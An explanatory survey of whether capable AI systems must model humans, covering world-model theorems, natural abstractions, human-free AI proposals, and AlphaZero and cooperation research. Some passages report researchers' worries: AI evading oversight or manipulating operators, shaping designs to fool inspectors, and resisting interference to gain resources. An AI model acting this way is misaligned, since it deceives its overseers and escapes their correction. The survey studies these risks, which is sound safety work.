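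The last row matters because "rare" means rare in a given state. Overrides may be rare on average but almost certain at five to the hour with the water above the mark, when the night operator is about to check the gauge. The system must then model that habit roughly correctly even with $n = 101$. So an agent that is competent over long horizons among people must contain information about their regular behaviour, but it may not have learned their rare interventions, such as an emergency shutdown that the operators have used once in twenty years. The bound is only a minimum, and a system may contain more information than its competence requires.

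To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that one limit on the failure rate holds for every goal. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. So the result doesn't seem to depend on agents being unrealistically consistent across goals, although an environment with 20 abstract states is much simpler than a river with a town on it.

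### Agents that need no model

Richens and colleagues also proved that the requirement disappears for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on any of the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely. For example, suppose a dam controller always picks the setting most likely to bring the water to its target by the next reading. It can do this perfectly whether operators override it once a year or once a day, as long as the same setting is best in both cases.

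An agent with one long-term goal falls in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from the observation that any particular policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal in only some possible environments. So a policy that is optimal for a single goal carries some information about the world, but not necessarily a full model of it. Game-playing systems and a controller that maximises only megawatt-hours are closer to this case than to the theorem's general agent.

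### Hidden people and random choices

The original theorem requires the agent to see everything and to act without randomness. A dam system cannot see what its operators are thinking, and many trained agents choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both requirements, though for random agents the failure rate must be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't act at random, much simpler goals with just two alternatives are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

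The extension to hidden states is less informative about people than it sounds, for reasons Cifuentes himself gives. The goals in his result refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't observe, so an agent can reach a goal without any sign of having done so. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent whose sensors always gave the same reading could be optimal while knowing nothing about its surroundings. Engineers usually score a system on what their sensors record, so a dam system with no sensor on the lower field would have no reason to learn who camps there. The goals also have no deadlines, so acting at random until the right situation turns up works as well as any other method. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

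Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, instead examine what an agent must keep in memory when it has to work out a hidden fact from experience. Suppose that either a cautious or a careless operator is on duty, and that the gauges look the same in both cases. The best action is a small release with the cautious operator and a large release with the careless one. Suppose also that the wrong choice loses 10 units of reward, and that the system always reaches this decision soon enough for discounting of future rewards to be negligible. Then a system that loses fewer than about 5 units on average with each operator must have different contents in its memory in the two cases. If the best action is the same for both operators, its memory need not differ.

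The memory may hold very little. A count of how often the gate has closed unexpectedly tonight could be enough to distinguish the two operators, and such a count falls far short of a theory of mind.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems cover only the environment in which the agent is competent. "General" here means able to reach many different goals in one environment, which may contain no people. The either-or tasks in the proof of Richens and colleagues involve a single agent finding its way around, so a system could meet every condition of the theorem in an environment of water and gates without containing anything about humans. The theorem's assumptions also don't fit people well. It assumes that probabilities stay fixed, but operators change their habits. It also assumes that the agent can return to any earlier state, which is impossible once a camper has drowned.

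Even where people are present, an agent may be competent in only some parts of its environment. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that a suboptimal agent that reacts only to the current state cannot keep any fixed failure rate across goals of unlimited length. They therefore certify what an agent knows one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends on that transition alone. For transitions that pass, their bound can be much tighter. With a failure rate of 0.1, bringing the error for the one-in-a-thousand override down to 0.0002 requires goals of about 8,300 steps, against 55,500 with the original bound. Outside those transitions, an agent may be completely wrong about how the world works and still succeed, provided that the errors don't affect its tasks. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with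 LLMs*, similarly conclude that agents that follow instructions in ordinary language must have partial models, covering the states and actions that matter for what users ask.

Nayebi (2026) proves related results in *What Capable Agents Must Know* for agents that do well only on average, and notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test. Goals about water and power test what a system knows about the operators, who can override it, but not what it knows about the campers.

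A table of probabilities could also contain all the relevant facts about people without the reusable representation that a concept requires. Suppose the gate closes unexpectedly after two openings in a thousand, once because of driftwood and once because of an operator. If the state records only that the gate has closed, a perfect model contains the number 0.002 and doesn't distinguish the two causes. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, similarly stresses that the proof of an earlier theorem on causal models leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

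The theorems also concern only prediction. In the formulas for regard, they constrain the probability $P$ but not $w$, the weight a system gives to how people fare. The engineer can infer the system's knowledge from its behaviour because she sets its goals. *Math for AI safety* also notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both a model and a goal from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour.

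### Would different minds arrive at the concept of a person?

Even if the theorems don't guarantee that a general agent will have a concept of people, the structure of the world might lead it to form one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims: many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly consist of information that stays relevant at a distance. His "telephone theorem" supports the last claim. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, noise wipes out most information as it travels, and only information that survives almost perfectly can matter far away. The exact motion of the molecules in a camper's arm makes no difference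 in the control room, but the presence of a person in the channel may.

Wentworth cites how babies learn words as everyday evidence. There are so many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples that a learner with no prior idea of what counts as a thing would need an astronomical number of examples, but a baby needs only one or two. The baby must have mostly formed the category before hearing the word. This is good evidence that humans have similar categories before they learn the words for them, but weaker evidence about machines, because babies also share a brain design and an evolutionary history.

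He also concedes that good performance alone doesn't force a system to use natural concepts. A system that scrambled all its inputs, computed on the scrambled version and unscrambled the result would behave just as well. He expects the extra pressure towards natural concepts to come from robustness, because training tends to favour strategies that still work when the data or the system's internal settings change a little.

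Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's. Two agents may make identical predictions from entirely different internal variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell take two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a hidden variable $\Lambda$ that one agent uses to explain how they are related. They require that:

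- once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation helps to predict the other;
- either observation is enough by itself to work out $\Lambda$.

Their example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so either part reveals it, and nothing else connects the motion of their molecules. At the dam, $X_1$ could be camera footage of the campsite, $X_2$ the warden's booking ledger and $\Lambda$ the number of people staying. If both conditions hold, any other agent that makes the same predictions and fully explains the link between footage and ledger must have variables that determine the number of campers. This is because the variables that explain the link must contain all the information the footage and ledger share, including the number of campers. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

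The guarantee is strong, but it assumes an agent that already predicts both the footage and the ledger. A controller that has only a water gauge does not need to account for how the two are related. The number of campers is also a simple fact about people. It would take much more to show that another mind must share our concept of what an operator believes, let alone of what is good for him. Wentworth's essay "Alignment By Default" discusses whether AI systems might learn human values in this way.

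### The case for alien concepts

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect the concepts of advanced AI to differ from ours. First, there may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and ours may reflect human needs and brains. Second, other concepts may be more useful than ours, just as new mathematics can make a hard problem easy. Third, if reality is very unlike our everyday picture of it, a system that models reality more accurately will move away from that picture.

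The essay argues that alien versions of concepts are likely in physics and mathematics, where humans keep replacing their own concepts, and in specialised domains, where a concept such as "pawn" makes sense only to someone who plays chess. It argues that they are unlikely for things we pick out by perception, including people. Once a system can reliably tell dogs from other things, there may be no better way to do it than by the features we use. This prediction applies only to systems that have already learned a category, and the essay distinguishes it from the claim that every system will learn that category.

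Its division also splits the human model into parts. A camera can pick out a person but not a belief. A statement like "The operator thinks the river is low" belongs to a theory that people use to explain one another, and an advanced system might replace that theory with one that predicts better and that we would struggle to recognise. So the category of people may be the easiest part of a human model to share, and the parts about minds and values may be harder.

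### Do the representations of trained models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Researchers test this by giving two networks matching inputs and comparing their representations. Some measures are based on whether the same inputs are close neighbours in both networks. For example, if a photograph of an angler is closest to photographs of swimmers and canoeists in one network, researchers check whether it is also closest to them in the other. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the whole arrangement of inputs.

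Gröger and colleagues re-tested the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that using larger networks and combining scores across many layers can both inflate measured similarity. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores chance would produce. After the correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which inputs are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, have since shown that the correction can remove a global trend when applied to the best score over many layers. It is therefore still unclear whether the whole arrangement converges, but the evidence for agreement about neighbours still holds. That agreement may be enough for a bare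 category of people, which only requires that people be grouped with people.

Models can also have similar representations without having learned the same thing about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they agreed mainly in how they processed inputs, and much less in how they then reasoned. On centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained networks only 0.612, so much of the resemblance must come from shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measured alignment may partly reflect chance correlations, and calls for tests of how a system uses its representations in a task. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus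 on what the models are converging towards.

Some older evidence concerns people directly. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in two early language models, BERT and ELMo, without specifying them in advance, and found one for whether a name belonged to a person. But both models had learned from human writing, where the difference between a person and a place affects almost every sentence. Convergence among models trained on texts and photographs made by people can't show what a system would learn without such data.

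Nayebi's work suggests that shared tests could explain convergence as well as a shared world could. He proved that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of prediction tests, and neither stores more than those tests require, their memories must be the same apart from relabelling. Systems whose tasks repeatedly require them to distinguish people from other things should therefore come to do so in similar ways. By the same theorem, two dam controllers tested only on water and power could have memories that match just as closely, with neither representing the campers.

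## Proposals for capable AI without a model of humans

Some safety researchers want developers to build systems that know as little as possible about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why. Most plans for safe AI at the time had the system learn what people want from their choices, ratings or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more engineers to try designs that avoid modelling people, though they didn't ask anyone to abandon the existing plans.

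### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking a system's work. In their example, an AI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on made-up cities, some outlandish, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far to trust these designs depends on whether the AI has a model of human judgement. Without such a model, a design that looks good probably is good, but an AI that has one may have aimed partly at making the design look good, and the developers cannot tell how much.

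For example, suppose an AI without a human model produces 50 sound designs and 50 flawed ones, and inspectors approve all the sound designs and 5 of the flawed ones. Then 50 of the 55 approved designs, or 91%, are sound. Now suppose the AI has a model of the inspectors, so its flawed designs have the kinds of flaws they overlook, and 40 of them pass. The inspectors are just as careful, but only 50 of the 90 approved designs, or 56%, are sound. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, compares human approval to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to measure what a system has learned. An AI that can predict approval is like a system that has already seen those examples.

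Leaving out the human model doesn't entirely remove this problem. If developers keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the system until its designs pass, they select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when developers step in, not throughout the system's search for a design. Their argument is strongest for tasks like transit, where travel times and breakdowns measure quality independently of anyone's opinion. A good care home is harder to define without asking its residents.

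Developers also make mistakes, and Kumar and Garrabrant think these are more dangerous in a system that knows what people want. A dam system with regard for people maximises $U(s') + w\,V(h')$. If a programmer gives $w$ a minus sign, the system will look for ways to harm the campers. A system whose goal covers only megawatt-hours might drown them as a side effect, but no single wrong sign could make it try to hurt them. OpenAI reported a mild version of this accident in 2019. A coding error reversed the reward while the company was training a language model on human ratings. The company had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

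Even an AI with the right values could attract threats. If it cares about the townspeople, an outsider can extort concessions from it by threatening to harm them.

A system that has gone wrong might also hide what it is doing, get round its operators' security or talk them out of intervening. A good model of human psychology makes all of this easier. Kumar and Garrabrant say that modelling humans is "very close to human manipulation in design space". This is rather loose, since by the same standard software that predicts which burglaries the police will solve is close to software that plans burglaries they won't solve. In 2021 Garrabrant explained that he was thinking of how hard it is for an overseer to tell the two apart. He thought that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to look inside a system and distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people. But he had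 no hope of distinguishing a very capable system that thinks about people to help them from one that thinks about them to manipulate them. A ban on all thought about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

Their remaining reasons apply mostly to very detailed models. A faithful enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such minds "mind crime". A system that searches for a good way to predict people might also produce a component with goals of its own, because people pursue goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people makes this only slightly more likely.

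### Difficulties they saw themselves

It isn't obvious what an AI without a model of humans would be good for. Even if it could prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, somebody would still have to work out which theorems and objects would lead to a better future. Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that giving such a machine to a few people, or to everyone, would bring that future about.

Precise instructions also tend to leave out something that people care about, as the flow limit at the dam left out the campsite. Developers could ask the AI to work out what vague instructions mean, but nobody knows how it could do that without a model of the people who wrote them. A system without a model of humans might also be less capable, if some kinds of thinking are best automated by copying how humans do them. The copy could contain a lot of information about human preferences that developers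 would find hard to separate out.

Finally, the task itself can reveal information about people. Nobody can specify a transit network without implying something about its passengers, such as how far they will walk and when they go to work. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them.

### What people leave behind

A system can also learn about people from the state of a place, even if it has never seen anyone there. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, describe a household robot that has to reach a purple door. Its owner, Alice, forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot can still infer that she wants the vase intact, because it is unbroken even though she has been walking around the room for some time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a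 carpet with no footprints, which suggests that people have deliberately walked around it.

Shah and colleagues wrote an algorithm that makes such inferences. Like the simulated car that attributed aims to a driver, it assumes that Alice mostly acts on a set of weights $\theta$, here on features such as the number of broken vases. For any choice of $\theta$, it can then calculate how probable the room's present state $s_0$ is:

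$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led to $s_0$. The algorithm looks for the $\theta$ that best explains the room as the robot finds it.

In the dam example, the equivalent of the vase might be a wooden footbridge across the channel. There is a 90% chance that the operators' releases would have washed the bridge away by now if they did not care about it, and a 1% chance if they did. A bridge that is still standing is therefore about ten times as probable if they cared (0.99 against 0.1). But if it crosses a side channel that the operators never had a reason to use, it would be standing in either case, and the system would learn nothing from it about what they want.

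In small simulated worlds, the algorithm passed several tests that simpler methods failed. When the robot had no instructions but saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, it began to pick apples. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and gave the train the last battery, whereas methods that penalise all side effects discouraged the robot from touching the battery. The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, and the robot walked through the vase. The robot avoided it when the researchers didn't give the algorithm Alice's starting position. The method also misses anything that people value but didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

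These experiments show that human preferences leave traces, but not that a system without a model of humans would find them. The researchers gave the algorithm the assumption that a person had been acting in the room, a description of how the room worked, and a list of features that might matter. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), trained a neural network to simulate events backwards from the observed state, and got fairly good results with simulated robots. The method still inferred a person's goals, and circumstances could mislead it. For example, Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it.

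*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that reinforcement learning agents learned the preferences of humans in their environment without being told to, and concludes that agents without at least simulated humans around them would not. This is mildly encouraging for designers who want an AI without a model of humans. A dam system rewarded only for generating power would gain nothing by learning why people have kept the footbridge, unless operators override the system whenever the bridge is at risk.

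### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a plan of this kind called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal activity to make sure that it reasons only about those subjects.

Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that really pursued its training objective. Hubinger thinks we probably would not if the objective were solving scientific problems, because the best possible solver would have reasons to acquire resources and resist interference, which would set it against people.

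Inner alignment is the problem of whether training will produce a model that pursues the intended objective. The hope is that a STEM AI that never thinks beyond its field will never become a dangerous problem-solver, but it could still design another AI that thinks about everything else. Hubinger therefore sees two options. Developers could prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could ensure that any such search ignores the consequences of its answers. He hopes that either would be easier if the AI does not model people, because modelling agents may make it more like an agent itself.

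A method is training-competitive if a developer that was ahead of its rivals could use it without losing its lead. Hubinger thought that whether STEM AI met this standard would depend on how hard science proved to be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. AI has since become extremely good at mathematics, but mostly through language models that were first trained on human writing. STEM AI would have to do without that training.

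Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. The plan has an obvious weakness here, since so much of that work involves people. Hubinger replies that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than everything else AI might do, and could help cure major diseases.

Hubinger sees a bigger problem if people want their first advanced AI to help make the second one safe. STEM AI is the only plan on his list whose AI could not do alignment research, because that research requires thinking about people, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it never does. Its technology could make powerful AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be safe. Developers might have it work on problems that would help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, although an emulated brain would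 be the most detailed human model possible. Hubinger is unsure how much such work would achieve.

### Garrabrant and Shah

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed these questions with Rohin Shah, the vase study's first author, who was then at DeepMind. Shah suggested rating systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model people, because a yes-or-no classification leads to too many mistakes. He claimed that a system's score depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. For example, a system that solves physics problems might score low even if people mark its answers, while one that sells things has to understand buyers however its developers train it.

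After Garrabrant's reply, they distinguished feedback on results from feedback on process. If people mark only results, such as whether a calculation is correct, their marks need contain very little information about them. But many safety plans also have people judge how the system reached its answer, and those judgements reflect how people think. Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He guessed that feedback on process might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a number he admitted he had made up. He thought it would give a sales or marketing system about 1% more.

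Designers of systems without a model of humans face a risk whether or not people judge the system's reasoning. If nobody does, the system may learn to think in ways that nobody understands or would approve of, but if people do, it learns about them. Garrabrant regarded these as two different kinds of risk and did not claim to know which was worse.

They also disagreed about whether a system could learn to reason well in general without learning from people. Shah granted that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already did useful science without learning from people. But he would have bet against the approach for science as a whole, because a system would have to discover reasoning through something like evolution, and copying it from humans seemed far easier. Garrabrant was not convinced that human reasoning is such a good model. He thought engineers might learn as much from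 theories of how an ideal reasoner would decide, which they could use without filling the system with facts about people.

Shah also doubted that such a system would stay safe as it became more capable. An AI that is somewhat better than humans at science but knows nothing about them can hardly plan to trick them. But a vastly more capable one with its own goals might study the outside world to get more resources and discover people there. It could then learn about them very quickly, and nothing in its training would have given it any regard for them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems permanently. He wanted to use them to gain time, or to produce some technology that would make a safer kind of AI possible.

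It is also unclear how much designers would have to leave out. A system that reasons about agents in general, as in game theory, might suspect that some agent is running its computer and try to manipulate that agent, without knowing that humans exist. Both men thought a ban should probably cover modeling agents in general. But Garrabrant worried that a system might need to think about agents to do anything very powerful.

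By the end, Shah still would not have put resources into human-free designs, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant did not expect his proposal to succeed either, but he was more pessimistic than Shah about the alternatives and thought the proposal deserved much more attention than it was getting.

### Altruists from another world

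Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes training AI agents among other minds but without knowledge of our world. The agents would grow up in simulated societies with little technology, often with magic in its place, and without words for concepts such as computers and simulations. They would have to cooperate and compete to survive. People outside the simulation would judge how well each agent served the others' interests, but the agents would never learn of these judgements and so could not adapt to please the judges. In one proposed final test, an agent that has gained power over its whole world must choose between keeping that power and giving up its life to bring all the others back. Cannell also wants to exclude religions in which gods reward kindness, since a believer might be kind only for the reward.

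Cannell expects such agents to learn what others want because they need to predict one another. The hard part is making them care. Each agent would start out seeking what Cannell calls empowerment, roughly the ability to influence its own future. Nobody could predict where in the agent's huge network its knowledge of others would form. Cannell's solution is to build in a crude detector that tends to be active at the same times as the learned representation of what others want. The correlation would show which part of the network to connect to the agent's goals. In the formula for regard, learning would supply $V$ and this connection would supply $w$. *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* warns that a brain-like AI whose programmers wrote the wrong reward function would end up "callously indifferent to human welfare".

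These agents would still have a concept of humans. Cannell describes them as having roughly human bodies and believing, with some justification, that they are human. They would also have a well-developed theory of mind. But they would know nothing about Earth or about us in particular, so the plan depends on whether their regard for one another would extend to humans they met later.

Hubinger raises this worry about a similar plan to train agents in an environment that rewards cooperation. The agents might cooperate with one another but not with us, just as we might not be very cooperative with aliens. Cannell's answer is to expose them to many kinds of agents with different values, so that they learn to help agents in general. He sees human sympathy for animals as evidence that such a mechanism can extend well beyond its original purpose. But people also farm and hunt animals, so this sympathy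 can be inconsistent.

Researchers have begun to run simulated societies for related purposes. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2025) tests how environmental pressures, cognitive limits and social arrangements affect which moral dispositions succeed. But its agents are language models, which have already learned about humans from text, and a test of Cannell's idea would need agents without that knowledge.

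Even an AI with a general wish to help other agents would have to recognise humans as agents. An AI that had developed among villagers who walk and talk might not recognise the night operator as an agent if it encountered him only as a series of gate closures. If it did recognise him, it would still have to work out what is good for him. Cannell suggests that it would be enough for an AI to protect people's empowerment, their ability to pursue whatever goals they are likely to have. Such a system would try hard not to drown a camper, since death would end her ability to pursue any goal. But it might give little weight to the harm from a water release that left her clinging to a tree all night, if she would be fine by the end of the week.

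## Systems trained without human data

Nobody has built a general AI scientist that knows nothing about people, but narrower systems of this kind have existed for years. The best-studied is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games. Researchers can use AlphaZero to study which concepts a system forms without human data, at least for board games, which they can't do with language models.

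### How AlphaZero learns

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with a randomly initialized neural network and gave the program only the rules of each game. The program then learned by self-play, which is reinforcement learning in which a system plays against or alongside copies of itself.

The network takes a position and produces a probability $p$ for each possible move and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. A search procedure then tries out continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not tried often. How often the search chose each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually better than the network's first guess because the search has looked at the replies. The program picks moves for both sides from $\pi$ until the game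 ends with a result $z$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities matched those from the search. The third stops the weights from growing too large. If the network gives a knight move a probability of 10% and the search settles on it 60% of the time, the second term raises the network's probability for that move during training. The next search starts from a better guess, so it finds better moves, and the network learns from those.

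After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions by rules people had written and tuned. Once fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

AlphaZero is human-free in the sense that its network has nothing from which to learn about humans. People invented chess and designed the network and the search, but the network's input contains only information such as the positions of the pieces, castling rights and move counts.

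### Human chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero nevertheless came to represent many of the concepts that human chess players use, though these are not concepts of humans. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for them with probes, which are simple classifiers or formulas that researchers train on a model's internal activity to test whether that activity carries particular information.

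The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and labelled each one for many concepts, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. Some of the labels came from Stockfish's formulas, and 116 came from code the researchers wrote. They ran the positions through AlphaZero, trained probes to predict each concept from the activity in each layer, and tested them on 30,000 new positions. Each probe computed only a weighted sum of the activity, so it could compute little about chess by itself. As controls, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights.

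Probes for many concepts did well on the trained network and poorly on both controls. In the paper's preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Probes could first read many concepts about 32,000 steps into the million-step training, around the time AlphaZero began to prefer standard openings. The values it gave the pieces also moved towards those people teach beginners.

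One probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. So the network represents something about what another player could do, even though it has only played against itself. A strict ban on modelling agents, of the kind Garrabrant and Shah discussed, might therefore rule out even a chess program.

Probes can show that information is present in the network, but they don't prove that the network uses it to choose moves. A probe for king safety may also have detected something that only correlates with king safety. Some concepts, including several about pawns, were hard to recover. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation of threats also matched Stockfish's less closely.

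Some concepts seem to come from chess itself, but some preferences depend on chance differences between training runs. In one position where experts consider two replies about equally good, two runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and two other runs gave the other reply 86% and 89%.

### Chess concepts that humans lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They compared the line of play that its search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction $c$ in the network's activity such that

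$$c \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; c \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t$ is the activity at that step. A direction of this kind may represent whatever the chosen plan was trying to bring about.

The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero solve new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them at least as well as AlphaZero's own games.

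Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. At first they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they found it in 24 of 51 new ones. They improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. All four players were taught, and the teaching may only have encouraged them to look for odd moves.

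In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmasters knew every element of this plan but had not thought of combining them in such a position. This fits the prediction in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* that unfamiliar concepts will turn up in specialised domains, although people could learn these ones.

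### Proteins and diamonds

"Without human data" can mean several things. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, learned to predict protein shapes from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, databases of protein sequences, and some of its own confident predictions. It did not learn from human language or records of how people behave. But its training data came from decades of human work and reflect which proteins scientists chose to study. AlphaFold has information about human haemoglobin but no concept of a person.

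DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no records of human play either. It learns a world model from its own trial and error, then practises on sequences of events that the model generates. The method worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. People still set its goal there by having the game reward each of a dozen milestones on the way to a diamond, such as getting wood or making an iron pickaxe.

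DreamerV3 and AlphaZero are general learning methods, but the systems they produce are not general. Hafner's team trained DreamerV3 from scratch for each task, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Human partners

AlphaZero can beat people without knowing anything about them because chess is competitive. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI expects its opponent to play perfectly and picks an option that guarantees it 3 points. If the human makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI expects its partner to play perfectly and picks an option that would give them 8 points each. If the human makes a mistake,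 they get 1 point each, the worst possible result.

Running a dam is partly cooperative. Suppose the system opens an upper gate, assuming that the night operator will open the lower one immediately, as a copy of itself would. The water will back up if he is away from the controls.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used the recordings to train two networks to imitate human players. One network was a practice partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other stood in for a human in tests. Other agents learned only by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

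The self-trained agents did extremely well with each other but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match the score of a network that simply imitated people. The agent that had practised with a human model did far better. With real people, it still beat the self-trained agents in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that varied partners could make up for the lack of human ones. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all the saved versions, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. The different starting points gave the partners different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the different stages of training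 gave them different levels of skill.

| Partner at test | Soups served, practising with partners at all stages of training | Soups served, practising with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating humans | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent outscored an agent that had trained with a human model, and the participants preferred playing with the Fictitious Co-Play agent. But the researchers recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the human model, so an agent trained with a better model might have scored higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent.

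Some of what an agent needs for working with people applies to any partner. It has to learn that partners make mistakes and have their own habits, and it can learn this from clumsy copies of itself. When such an agent meets a human, it may treat them as another such partner, which is already a rudimentary model of a human.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent had practiced with partners who were bad at the task, but all of them had learned to pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that when a player preferred to cook with tomatoes, although onion soup was the better strategy, the agent put onions in the tomato soup and made it worthless. The paper recommends adding practice partners with a range of preferences, so someone has to think about what people might want. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023),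 25 people played with four agents in one of the kitchens. One agent, CoMeDi, did better than the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner.

### Diplomacy

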